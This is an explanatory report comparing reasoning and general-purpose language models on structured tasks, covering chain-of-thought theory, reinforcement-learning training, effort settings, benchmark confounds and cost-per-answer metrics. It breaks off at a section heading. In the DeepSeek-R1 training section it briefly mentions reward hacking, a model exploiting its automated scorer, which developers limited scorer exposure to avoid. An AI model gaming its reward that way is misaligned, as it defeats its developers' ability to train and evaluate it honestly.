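# Reasoning models and general-purpose language models on structured analysis tasks: accuracy, time and token cost

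## What is a reasoning model, and what is a structured analysis task?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate work before it answers. A general-purpose model answers directly or after a short explanation. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and most large developers now build the ability into their main models. The intermediate work can greatly improve accuracy, especially in mathematics and programming, but users wait longer and pay more because providers charge for the text a model generates. Structured analysis tasks have defined inputs, explicit rules or categories, and answers that someone can check, which makes them useful for testing whether the gain in accuracy justifies the added time and expense.

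Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, writes that "reasoning" in this field means only that the model outputs an intermediate trace that works through the question step by step, and advises against taking the word literally. The same caution applies to "thinking", the vendors' word for the phase in which the model writes that trace.

### Why writing out steps helps

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The two gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, use a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). To produce a token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs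 the model again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs.

Every round uses the same number of layers. The larger gpt-oss model has 36, and each token goes through all of them whether the question is about the capital of France or the product of two nine-digit numbers. A layer can build only on the layers below it, so if the model must give its answer in the next token, it has 36 stages in which to work it out. Intermediate steps lift this limit because what the model works out in one round becomes text that the bottom layer can read in the next.

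Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model divides 1071 by 462 and writes down the remainder, 147. It then divides 462 by 147, which leaves 21, and 147 by 21, which leaves no remainder, so the answer is 21. Each division uses the remainder from the one before, so writing the remainders down lets the model do one easy division at a time.

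*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) makes this argument formally for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Without intermediate steps, a transformer's depth limits how many computations it can perform one after another, but T intermediate steps raise that number to T. In the paper's experiments, transformers without intermediate steps either had to be very deep to solve serial problems or could not solve them.

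What a transformer can compute also depends on the length of its chain. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a chain adds very little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the chain grows in proportion to the input, the model can recognise every regular language, roughly the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one reading. A transformer without a chain cannot do this if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold. With a chain of polynomial length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Proofs of this sort typically have the transformer imitate a simple computing machine, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains. The tokens it writes record the machine's current state and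 the contents of its memory, so the chain provides storage as well as extra computation.

These theorems concern what a transformer with suitable weights could compute. They do not promise that training will find those weights.

Thinking tokens are the tokens a model writes before its final answer. Generated tokens are the thinking tokens plus the tokens of the visible answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both bill customers for thinking tokens as output but withhold the raw thinking text. A sample usage record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* shows 348 output tokens, of which 312 were thinking tokens, so the customer pays for all 348 but sees only about 36.

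### How training produces long chains

Before o1, people mostly got models to write intermediate steps by putting worked examples in the prompt or adding "Let's think step by step". OpenAI instead trained o1 to produce these steps. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributes o1's ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It gives few details of the method. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students on which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time. Human graders also preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, though not for some language tasks.

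A detailed recipe came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its model R1 along with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The method is easiest to see in R1-Zero, an experimental sibling. DeepSeek's researchers started from a base model that had learned to continue text but had had no training in following instructions, and ran 10,400 training steps. Each step worked roughly like this:

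1. Take 32 questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming problems with test cases.
2. Have the model write 16 attempts at each question, with the working inside one pair of markers and the answer inside another.
3. Score each attempt by fixed rules, for a correct final answer and for correct use of the markers. The working itself earns nothing.
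4. Compare each attempt with the whole group of 16 at the same question. Its "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
5. Adjust the model's weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so, within limits on how far one update may move the model.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 use the markers properly, each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the question, so useful questions are ones the model gets right only some of the time.

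This reward does not take length into account, but R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The most likely explanation is that when the model happened to check a result or try a second approach, it was right more often, so training made checking and retrying more common. At one point the model began to write "wait" much more often while reviewing its own steps, which the researchers called an "aha moment". Late in the run, they raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

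The base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on some web pages that contained answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks the ability to reason was latent in the base model, and that hard questions and a reliable checker brought it out.

R1-Zero's reasoning chains were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of readable example chains, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It followed this with supervised training on both reasoning and ordinary material, and a last round of reinforcement learning in which other models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used models to score general answers only in the final 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead the model to exploit the scorer, a failure known as reward hacking.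 The recipe works where a program can check whether an answer is correct, but nobody had an equally dependable checker for tasks such as writing.

### From separate products to a single model

At first, customers chose between separate general-purpose and reasoning models, such as GPT-4o and o1 or DeepSeek-V3 and R1. Hybrid models then combined both modes in one set of weights, with a switch between them. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) singles out the switch in Alibaba's Qwen3 because it allows a direct comparison of the two modes in the same model. Together AI, which hosts models with published weights, lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.6 Plus as hybrids, all with thinking on by default.

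In many of the newest models the switch is gone. Anthropic documents the change for its Claude models:

| Claude models | Thinking, if the request does not mention it | Can the caller turn it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to 4.8, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Off | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | On | Yes |
| Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | On | Only at high effort or below |
| Sonnet 5.5 | On | Only the thinking before the response, at high effort or below |
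| Opus 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | On | No |

In July 2026, Moon sent several Claude models a request with thinking explicitly disabled (*The Price of Thinking*, 2026). Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 accepted it, but Fable 5 returned an error.

OpenAI added an option to turn reasoning off, then dropped it from some later models. Its reasoning models before GPT-5.1 had no "none" setting, according to Microsoft's documentation page *ReasoningEffort type*; GPT-5.1 introduced one and made it the default. GPT-5.6 still accepts "none", according to OpenAI's migration guide, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not, according to its guide to reasoning models. Two of the hybrids on Together AI's list have successors, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, that always use reasoning, at least as offered by Tinfoil, another hosting service.

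Callers cannot turn off thinking on current Claude models, but the model can still skip it. Thinking is adaptive, meaning that the model determines for each request whether to think and for how long. The model may answer a simple factual question without thinking, and Anthropic warns developers that no setting guarantees thinking.

### Effort settings and how models learn them

The caller usually has a reasoning effort setting instead, with levels such as low, medium and high, which influences how much reasoning the model does but doesn't set a token budget. A separate parameter caps the total number of generated tokens, and a model that reaches the cap stops, possibly before it has written any answer.

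In models whose developers have published the method, the setting is part of the text the model reads. For gpt-oss, it is a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message. OpenAI trained the models to write longer chains at higher levels. *K2-V2* (2025), another model with three levels, learned them from supervised examples, each with a special marker for its level at the start of the chain. Its developers used the larger gpt-oss model to help generate these examples.

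The fullest public account is in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). There the system prompt contains a number from 1 to 100, and during reinforcement learning DeepSeek subtracts a length penalty from the reward:

penalty = the smaller of C and k(b) × (thinking tokens ÷ a reference length)

Here b is the effort number, C caps the deduction, and k(b) is the deduction per token at that effort. It falls exponentially as effort rises, following k(b) = k₀ · exp(−(b − b_min)/τ), where b_min is the lowest effort in training. Raising the effort by τ cuts the deduction per token to about 37% of its previous value. At low effort, an extra thousand tokens are therefore worth writing only if they noticeably improve the chance of a right answer, while at high effort they add almost nothing to the deduction. DeepSeek compares attempts only with others at the same effort level. Training covers only some effort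 numbers, but the model also responds to values in between.

DeepSeek offers three of these values, 50, 75 and 100, under the names low, high and max, so "low" is the middle of the scale. Labels also differ in meaning between vendors. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business data work, reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treat medium as high, GLM 5.3 Flash treats both low and medium as high, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max treat extra-high as high. Claude Haiku 4.5 has no effort setting. Whether a higher setting reliably gives better answers has to be tested separately.

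### What "general-purpose model" can still mean

At the end of 2026, "general-purpose language model" describes a way of running a model more than a kind of model. The term still fits older models that never had a thinking phase, such as GPT-4o, and hybrids with thinking switched off, such as Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 set to "none". Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are not sold in a version without thinking, so the closest options are the lowest effort setting or a different model from the same company.

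A hybrid model with thinking turned off still differs from an older general-purpose model. Its training included reinforcement learning on hard problems, which may well improve its short answers. It can also write out reasoning steps in its visible answer, which gives some of the same benefit as thinking.

Whether a model is thinking depends on the request's settings as well as the model's name. Thinking is off by default in Claude Opus 4.8 and on by default in Sonnet 5. Of 150 calls Moon made to Sonnet 5 without setting thinking or effort, 140 were billed for thinking tokens.

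### Four kinds of structured task

This kind of reinforcement learning needs answers that can be checked, so structured tasks should suit reasoning models. But the published training recipes rely mainly on mathematics and code rather than documents such as invoices and contracts. It helps to sort structured tasks by what they require the model to do.

Some structured analysis tasks, called sequential tasks, consist of steps that depend on the results of earlier ones. They include logic puzzles, long calculations and planning. For example, the task might be to work out when job D finishes. Job A starts at 9:00 and takes two hours. Jobs B and C can start once A is done, and take three and four hours. D can start once both B and C are done and takes one hour, so it finishes at 16:00. The theory about depth and written steps applies most directly to sequential tasks.

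Other tasks ask the model to apply rules to documents or tables. Suppose a company reimburses up to $60 for a dinner, or up to $120 if a client was present, and an employee submits receipts for dinners costing $75 alone, $140 with a client and $50 alone. The company owes $60, $120 and $50, for a total of $230. Each step is simple, but the model has to find the right rule for every line without missing any. Writing out the steps can help by serving as a checklist.

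Assigning categories usually takes less reasoning. Given the message "You charged me twice in March" and the labels billing, delivery and technical fault, the model should pick billing. A single pass through its layers may be enough. OpenAI lists classification as a common use for the "none" reasoning effort setting.

The last kind is recalling facts, such as the year in which the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War. The model either has 1648 stored in its weights or does not. Wani and colleagues say that extra thinking cannot reliably recover missing facts. It might still help a model rule out a wrong candidate.

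These task categories overlap. Wani and colleagues classify GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, as knowledge recall, whereas OpenAI presented it in 2024 among its reasoning benchmarks. Both labels are defensible, since a chemistry question can require recalling a fact and then doing a calculation. Adding the relevant page of a handbook to the prompt can also turn a question of recall into one of applying a rule to a document.

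## How can the two kinds of model be compared fairly?

A fair test of thinking would compare models that differ only in whether thinking is switched on. This is hard to arrange because developers who build a reasoning model usually change the training data too, and often the size and price. A gap between two models can come from any of these changes. Researchers use four designs to deal with this problem, each suited to a somewhat different question.

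### Four designs

The easiest method is to give the same questions to different models. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) compared three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, with three general-purpose ones, including GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, on competition mathematics. This comparison tells a buyer which of those products performs better. But if o3 beats Llama, the result doesn't show how much of the lead comes from thinking and how much from OpenAI having trained a better model. Wani and colleagues accept the same ambiguity for Google's Gemini models, which had no version without thinking, so they compare them with the general-purpose model from any company that scored highest on the benchmark.

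Comparing related models from one vendor removes some of these differences, but it can still mislead. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-4B, a small hybrid model from Alibaba run with thinking on, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later model of the same size that has no thinking phase. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.7% over four mathematics benchmarks, while the later model averaged 71.8% and used about 40% fewer tokens. The later model probably scored higher because it had better training, rather than because thinking lowers accuracy. At 3,573 tokens per answer, it was also clearly writing out many steps in its visible text.

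The cleanest design is a paired comparison on the same weights. Zeng and colleagues also ran Qwen3-4B twice, changing only the flag that enables thinking. Accuracy rose from 53.0% to 77.1%, and the average number of generated tokens from 1,943 to 8,728. So thinking appears to cost this model 6 points or to gain it 24, depending on the baseline. (The settings of the two tests must have differed as well, since the thinking mode scored 65.7% in one and 77.1% in the other.)

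Even on the same weights, "off" may not mean that reasoning stops. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, had another language model judge the answers that three Qwen3 models gave with thinking off. The judge found step-by-step reasoning in the visible text of 92% to 100% of them. To see how much this matters, the researchers trained three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model on 80,000 examples each: one on long reasoning chains, one on short answers and one on a mixture. These are the results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

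| Training examples | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Long chains only | 86.7%, 4,341 tokens | – |
| Short answers only | – | 53.1%, 430 tokens |
| Both (hybrid) | 86.1%, 4,539 tokens | 77.4%, 2,971 tokens |

Turning on the hybrid's thinking gains 8.7 points, while the gap between the two specialised models is 33.6 points. The hybrid wrote almost 3,000 tokens even with thinking off, so it already got most of the benefit by reasoning in its visible answers. It got much less of that benefit on the harder AIME 2024 problems, where it wrote 854 tokens with thinking off and got only 5% right. An on/off test therefore measures how much the switch helps someone who already has the hybrid, which can be far less than the full benefit of long reasoning chains.

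The last design runs one model at several effort levels. This keeps the weights fixed, and it is often the only controlled test available for models whose thinking callers can't turn off. On *OckBench*, a benchmark of mathematics, coding and science questions, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 86.0% at medium effort to 90.0% at extra-high effort, which used 2.8 times as many tokens (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025). This design measures how much more thinking helps, but it can't measure how much thinking helps overall unless one of the levels is no thinking.

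### What else can distort a comparison

Output limits are probably the most damaging confound. A thinking model that reaches its limit before answering usually scores nothing on that question. A general-purpose model with short answers rarely gets near the limit, so a tight limit handicaps only the thinking model. In *You Only Think Once* (2026), Qwen3.5-2B, a small model that reads images as well as text, used up a 32,000-token limit without finishing on 31.8% of its attempts at mathematics problems with diagrams. When it reached an answer, it was right 62.2% of the time, more often than when it answered directly. That figure overstates how accurate it would be with a higher limit, because the questions it finished were probably the easier ones.

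A token limit can even reverse a ranking. Zeng and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly and allowed it up to 8,192 tokens per answer, but limited Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 2,048 thinking tokens. The retrained Qwen scored 62.7% and Gemini 54.4%. When they raised Gemini's limit to 8,000 tokens, it scored 88.0%, and its score on AIME 2025 rose from 10% to 80%. Gemini used only 2,581 tokens on average, so the average alone would not have shown how many hard questions the old limit had cut short.

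Reporting the share of answers that hit the token limit helps make a comparison fair. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for two training methods under a 2,048-token cap. On one test, 41.9% of chains from the first method and 35.5% from the second reached the cap, so the paper treats the accuracy comparison as descriptive. Moon allowed 64,000 tokens per answer, and none of the 360 calls in the main test reached that limit.

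Grading also introduces errors. A program has to find the answer in the model's text before checking it, and may count a correct number in an unexpected format as wrong. Moon's program uses only the last claim of the form "Answer: N", even if that claim is malformed and an earlier one is not. Moon set this rule before looking at any results and sorted each call into one of five outcomes: correct, wrong, no answer because of the token limit, no answer for another reason, or a failure by the provider. Some of Claude Sonnet 5's failures were replies with no text, which a plain accuracy score would count as wrong answers. Zellinger and Thomson instead had Llama 3.1 405B compare each answer with the reference solution, although it was also one of the six models being tested.

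Failed calls can distort the token count too. Du and colleagues count them as wrong but leave them out of the token average, which will look too low if calls fail because a chain of reasoning has run for too long. The non-reasoning baseline can also malfunction. On an instruction-following test, Grok 4.20 produced 870,000 output tokens without reasoning, against 48,000 with it. Wani and colleagues suspected an endless loop or a similar fault and left the pair out of their averages.

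Contamination means that a model has seen the test questions, or close copies of them, in training. A memorised answer needs no working, so contamination may well help a model most when its reasoning is turned off, which would hide part of the gain from reasoning. Moon found a likely case in a preliminary run. Sonnet 5 at low effort answered two AIME 2025 questions correctly in about 10 billed tokens each, too few to contain any hidden reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the questions in the same positions on the 2026 exam. Moon therefore used the 2026 exam, which took place in February, about a month after the stated end of Anthropic's training data. That margin is narrow, and the difference in token counts does not prove that the models had not seen the newer questions. Zellinger and Thomson took their questions from the published training portion of the MATH benchmark to get enough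 hard ones, and acknowledge that the models may have seen similar material.

Finally, a researcher who counts only the text on the screen will miss the thinking tokens. The total has to come from the provider's usage record, which *CoIn* (2025) points out that customers cannot verify. Moon checked the recorded costs against the change in the account balance, which confirms what the provider charged but not what the model wrote. Models also divide text into tokens differently, but this matters less. Du and colleagues ran several models' tokenizers over the same output and found that the counts differed by at most 10%.

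### Accuracy per token and the Token Economy Score

The simplest way to combine accuracy with tokens is to divide one by the other:

accuracy per token = accuracy ÷ average generated tokens

Qwen3-4B's accuracy per thousand tokens is 27.3 percentage points with thinking off and 8.8 with it on. Thinking cuts the score to about a third, even though the model gets 24 more questions in every hundred right. The measure rewards brevity too much. A program that picked one of four options at random and wrote a single token would average 25,000 points per thousand tokens, far more than Qwen3-4B scores in either mode.

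Du and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a penalty for length:

OckScore = accuracy − λ × ln(1 + average generated tokens ÷ 10,000), with λ = 10

The logarithm keeps the penalty moderate, so a short wrong answer can't score highly. But the choice of λ can decide close comparisons. GPT-5.5 scores 82.2 at medium effort and 81.6 at extra-high. With λ at 5, the order reverses, and the scores are 84.1 and 85.8. The benchmark's overall ranking of 37 models and settings is still fairly stable for λ between 5 and 15.

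Wani and colleagues measure the gain from thinking instead of the overall level. Their Token Economy Score is

Token Economy Score = (accuracy with thinking − accuracy without) ÷ token multiplier

where accuracy is in percentage points and the token multiplier is the average number of generated tokens with thinking divided by the average without it. For the Qwen3-4B pair, the gain is 77.1 − 53.0 = 24.1 points and the multiplier is 8,728 ÷ 1,943 = 4.49, so the score is about 5.4.

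Wani and colleagues treat a score of 1 as break-even, meaning that a gain of five points is just worth five times the tokens. They say that this is a convention, and that users who value accuracy more or less highly should move the threshold. There is no economic reason to choose 1, and the score depends on the units used for accuracy. If accuracy were a fraction instead of a percentage, the Qwen3-4B score would be 0.054. Their scale would also label a half-point gain "marginal", with a score of 0.5, even if it needed no extra tokens.

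The multiplier also ignores absolute size. Going from 20 tokens to 90 counts the same as going from 20,000 to 90,000, though the second adds a thousand times as many tokens. For Qwen3-4B, the increase was 6,785 tokens per question, or about 280 for each point gained. Negative scores are even harder to compare. A five-point loss scores −2.5 at twice the tokens but −0.5 at ten times the tokens, so the more wasteful result gets the better score.

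The score needs careful interpretation when accuracy is near the top or bottom of a benchmark's range. On a saturated benchmark, where strong models are all so accurate that it can no longer separate them, thinking has little room to improve accuracy. If a model already gets 97% without thinking, then thinking at Qwen3-4B's multiplier of 4.5 can score at most 0.67, even if it removes every remaining error. Near the bottom, a rise from 1% to 10% at the same multiplier scores 2.0, even though the model still gets nine in ten questions wrong. Wani and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score together with the accuracy figures.

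### Cost per correct answer

Token counts leave out the fact that some models charge many times more per token than others. Cost per correct answer includes it:

cost per correct answer = total spending, failed attempts included ÷ number of correct answers

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) define the same quantity for a single problem as the expected cost of an attempt divided by its probability of success. If an attempt costs $0.10 and succeeds one time in five, a correct answer takes five attempts on average, for an expected cost of $0.50. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite. To keep the figures finite, they also estimate what a qualified human would charge and use the cheapest option, human or model, for each problem.

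This reasoning assumes that attempts are independent. Zellinger and Thomson object that a model that is right on 60% of a benchmark will not necessarily be right 60% of the time on any particular question, so repeating a question may just repeat the mistake. In Moon's data, for example, Sonnet 5 with no effort setting gave the same wrong answer to question 11 in all five attempts. The objection applies less to the definition for a single problem, which uses that problem's own success rate, than to the common shortcut of dividing a benchmark's average cost by its average accuracy. That shortcut is still a useful summary of what a batch of work cost, but it does not measure the cost of getting every answer right, and retrying only helps if someone can recognise the correct answer.

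An average can also hide how expensive the last few correct answers are. Moon gave the 30 questions of AIME 2026 once each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, without setting an effort level. Terra got 28 right at an average of $0.023 a call, or $0.025 per correct answer. Fable got all 30 right at $0.216 a call. For someone who already has Terra, the more useful figure is the price of the additional correct answers:

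(30 × $0.2158 − 30 × $0.0232) ÷ (30 − 28) = $5.78 ÷ 2 = $2.89

That is more than a hundred times the average cost of Terra's correct answers. But it depends on the two questions Terra missed. If Terra had missed one, the figure would be $5.78, and if it had missed four, $1.44. Moon's 95% intervals for accuracy overlap, at 77.9% to 99.2% for Terra and 88.4% to 100% for Fable. The models disagreed on two questions, and even with equally accurate models, both disagreements would favour the same one half the time. If the models were equally accurate, the extra money would buy no extra correct answers, and the cost of one would have no upper limit.

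The costs are uncertain too. A single call accounted for $1.99 of the $6.47 that Moon spent on Fable, and the interval for Fable's average cost runs from $0.11 to $0.37. The comparison is also between two companies' products at their default settings, which were medium effort for Terra and high effort for Fable, so the $2.89 does not measure the cost of reasoning alone.

### Putting a price on errors and waiting

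Whether $2.89 is a good price depends on what a wrong answer costs. Zellinger and Thomson build this into the comparison. The user states the most they would pay to avoid one error and to save one second of waiting, and the method adds everything up:

total cost per question = cost of the call + price of waiting × seconds + price of an error × error rate

The total also includes a term for questions that the system declines to answer. The best model is the one with the lowest total, so it can differ between users.

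If waiting is free and an error costs $1, Terra is cheaper. With an error rate of 2 in 30, its total cost per question is $0.023 + $0.067 = $0.09, compared with $0.216 for Fable, which made no errors. If an error costs $10, Terra's total rises to $0.69 and Fable is much cheaper. The totals are equal when an error costs $2.89, the same figure as before, because one more correct answer means one fewer error. If Fable also took ten seconds longer on average, and the user valued waiting time at a cent a second ($36 an hour), the threshold would rise to about $4.39. All of these figures are uncertain because they depend on a difference of only two questions.

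The difficult part is finding the price of an error. Zellinger and Thomson work through medical diagnosis as an example, using malpractice claims:

1. A successful lawsuit costs about $500,000, and about two thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine error.
2. A doctor faces a claim about once in 13.5 years, or once in roughly 100,000 diagnoses.
3. About one diagnosis in 100 is wrong.
4. An error therefore leads to a lawsuit with a probability of (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ 1/100, or about 1 in 1,500, which makes its expected cost about $333.

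This figure is the cost to the doctor or the insurer. Most misdiagnosed patients never sue, and the calculation leaves out the harm to them, so a hospital that cared about its patients would use a much higher number. The method also assigns every error the same cost, although a mistake that a colleague notices at once costs far less than one that nobody catches.

This method makes the user's values explicit, whereas the Token Economy Score leaves them implicit in a threshold of 1. It also lets a user check whether the choice of model changes over a plausible range of prices. Often it doesn't, so a rough guess at the prices is enough. In Zellinger and Thomson's test, when waiting was priced at zero, the threshold above which reasoning models were the better choice was very low, although the paper gives it as $0.01 in the abstract and $0.20 in the results.

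### A test with the same setting on both sides

Moon's main experiment shows how much results can differ between two requests that should have the same effect. One request set Claude Sonnet 5's effort to "high", and the other left effort unset, which also defaults to high according to Anthropic's documentation. Moon sent each of the 30 AIME 2026 questions five times in each form on 18 July 2026.

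| | "High" stated | Effort omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 139 of 150 (92.7%) | 137 of 150 (91.3%) |
| 95% interval for accuracy | 83.3% to 100% | 81.3% to 98.7% |
| Average cost per call | $0.0803 | $0.0700 |
| Median cost per call | $0.0417 | $0.0409 |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.0867 | $0.0766 |

The intervals are wide because Moon treated the test as 30 questions, not 150, since five attempts at one question give little information about the others. To get each interval, Moon drew 30 questions at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the result using all the calls for each question drawn. Moon repeated this 10,000 times.

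The difference in accuracy was 1.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to +4.7, so the experiment doesn't show whether there was any difference. Both versions also scored above 90%, which left little room for a difference to appear. When "high" was stated, however, calls cost $0.0103 more on average, about 15%, and the interval, from $0.0020 to $0.0197, excludes zero. The median costs were nearly equal, so the gap comes mostly from the more expensive calls.

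The experiment can't measure the value of higher effort or of thinking, because neither side used low or medium effort and both used thinking on more than nine calls in ten. It therefore doesn't show that high effort costs more and achieves nothing. It also doesn't show why the costs differed. Stating the setting may have an effect that the documentation doesn't mention. The difference could also be due to chance, since a few very long chains can move the average and 30 questions are few for this kind of interval. The order of the calls may also have mattered, because Moon queued the "high" request first in every pair. If the service behaved differently for the earlier request, that would look like an effect of the setting. Randomising the order would have ruled out this explanation.

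## How much more accurate are reasoning models on problems with many dependent steps?

If written steps let a model do more computations one after another, reasoning models should have their largest lead on problems whose later steps depend on earlier ones. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in February 2025, the best reasoning model scored 44.8% and the best general-purpose model scored 9.8%. Its 23 tasks include logic puzzles, temporal arithmetic and geometry, as well as less formal tasks such as understanding humour. Each is a harder version of a task in BIG-Bench Hard, an older benchmark. Leading models had become almost perfect on much of that benchmark.

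Both figures are harmonic means. For accuracies a₁ to aₙ on n tasks,

harmonic mean = n ÷ (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₙ)

One very low score can greatly lower the harmonic mean. Suppose a model gets 50% on 22 tasks and 1% on the last. Its ordinary average is 47.9%, but its harmonic mean is 23 ÷ (22/50 + 1/1) = 16.0%. If the last score rises to 25%, the ordinary average rises by one point and the harmonic mean triples to 47.9%. A score of 9.8% therefore doesn't mean the model got one question in ten right, and a reasoning model could have gained much of its lead on a few tasks where general-purpose models nearly always failed. The comparison also uses the best model of each kind, so some of the gap may come from differences other than thinking.

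Scores have risen a lot since then. On LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* leaderboard, Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small Google model, ranks first of nine with 74.4%. The page doesn't show which kind of average it uses, so the figure may not be comparable with 44.8%. The leaderboard probably also leaves out the strongest current models, since a model of that size ranks first.

### Formal logic

PrOntoQA generates true-or-false logic questions. A question might state that every mammal is a reptile, every reptile is blue and Rex is a mammal, add a few irrelevant rules, and ask whether Rex is blue. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) generated 300 of these problems and gave them to leading models from three dates. The problems needed one, two or three steps and had premises that contradict everyday knowledge. By their method, a score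 between about 41% and 59% is consistent with guessing.

The models from December 2023 usually wrote only "True" or "False" and were the least accurate. Most of the September 2024 models wrote about a hundred times as many tokens because they reasoned step by step in their visible answers without being asked. By June 2025, two reasoning models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost perfectly accurate.

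McGinness and Baumgartner credit thinking for the improvement between 2024 and 2025, but the newer models also had nine more months of other improvements. They have stronger evidence that writing out steps helps in general. The 2024 models were significantly better than the 2023 model GPT-4 only when the prompt contained no worked example. When given an example to follow, GPT-4 wrote out its steps too, and most of the gap closed.

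Another method needed no long chain of reasoning. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters translated each problem into a formal notation, and Z3, a conventional logic solver, solved it. This method was also nearly perfect, and it used about a fifth of the computation that DeepSeek's R1 needed.

*FormalProofBench* (2026) tests models on writing graduate-level mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In its only direct comparison of thinking on and off, DeepSeek V3.2 proved 3.0% of the theorems with thinking and 8.0% without it. Both modes took a little over an hour per theorem and cost almost the same, so turning thinking on seems to have changed the amount of work very little. Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking had the highest score, 33.5%, but the benchmark has no result for it without thinking.

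### Does task structure matter more than difficulty?

*The Reasoning Tax*, by Wani and colleagues, covers more kinds of task than any of these tests. It draws on 151 runs, each of one model configuration on one of seven benchmarks, and compares a reasoning model with a baseline 77 times. Most of the accuracy and token figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The paper measures return with the Token Economy Score, which is the points of accuracy gained divided by the token multiplier. A score of 1 is break-even.

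| Benchmark | Content | Structure, as classified in the paper | Difficulty, as rated in the paper | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | Sequential inference | Hard | Highest of the seven |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | Sequential inference | Medium-hard | Above break-even |
| IFBench | Instructions with several constraints | Instruction following | Medium | Above break-even |
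| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | Frontier-domain reasoning | Very hard | Slightly positive |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Knowledge recall | Hard | Low |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic multiple choice | Knowledge recall | Medium-hard | Low |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | Frontier-domain reasoning | Extreme | Unclear, as baselines score near zero |

Wani and colleagues conclude that a task's structure predicts the return on thinking better than its difficulty does. In their table, AIME and GPQA have the same difficulty rating, as do LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, and the sequential test in each pair has the higher return. The order also holds for GPT-5.2 at medium effort, whose return is 8.0 on AIME, 3.3 on LiveCodeBench and 1.3 on MMLU-Pro. Even the MMLU-Pro figure is above break-even, so thinking can still be worthwhile on recall tasks despite their low average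 return.

Another possible explanation for the low returns on MMLU-Pro is limited headroom: strong general-purpose models already do well on it, so there is little room for improvement. Returns would then be low even if its questions needed several steps. Wani and colleagues mention both recall and limited headroom as causes of low returns but don't separate them, and they leave adjusting the score for headroom to later work.

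The classification also has problems. The paper puts IFBench in its own class when describing the benchmarks, but the conclusion groups it with AIME and LiveCodeBench as a sequential task. With only seven benchmarks, reclassifying one makes a real difference. The classification of GPQA matters even more, because if it counted as reasoning, the paper would have a hard reasoning test with a low return.

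GPQA mixes recall with calculation, and returns on it vary by model. GPT-5.5 at high effort (1.15) and Qwen3.5-397B (1.23) score above break-even, while DeepSeek V4 Pro at high effort (0.68) scores below it.

The results support the narrower claim that thinking improves accuracy more per token on competition mathematics and programming than on academic multiple-choice questions. The paper does not statistically separate the effect of problem structure from that of difficulty, and seven benchmarks would be too few for a convincing test.

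### The Grok 4.20 pair

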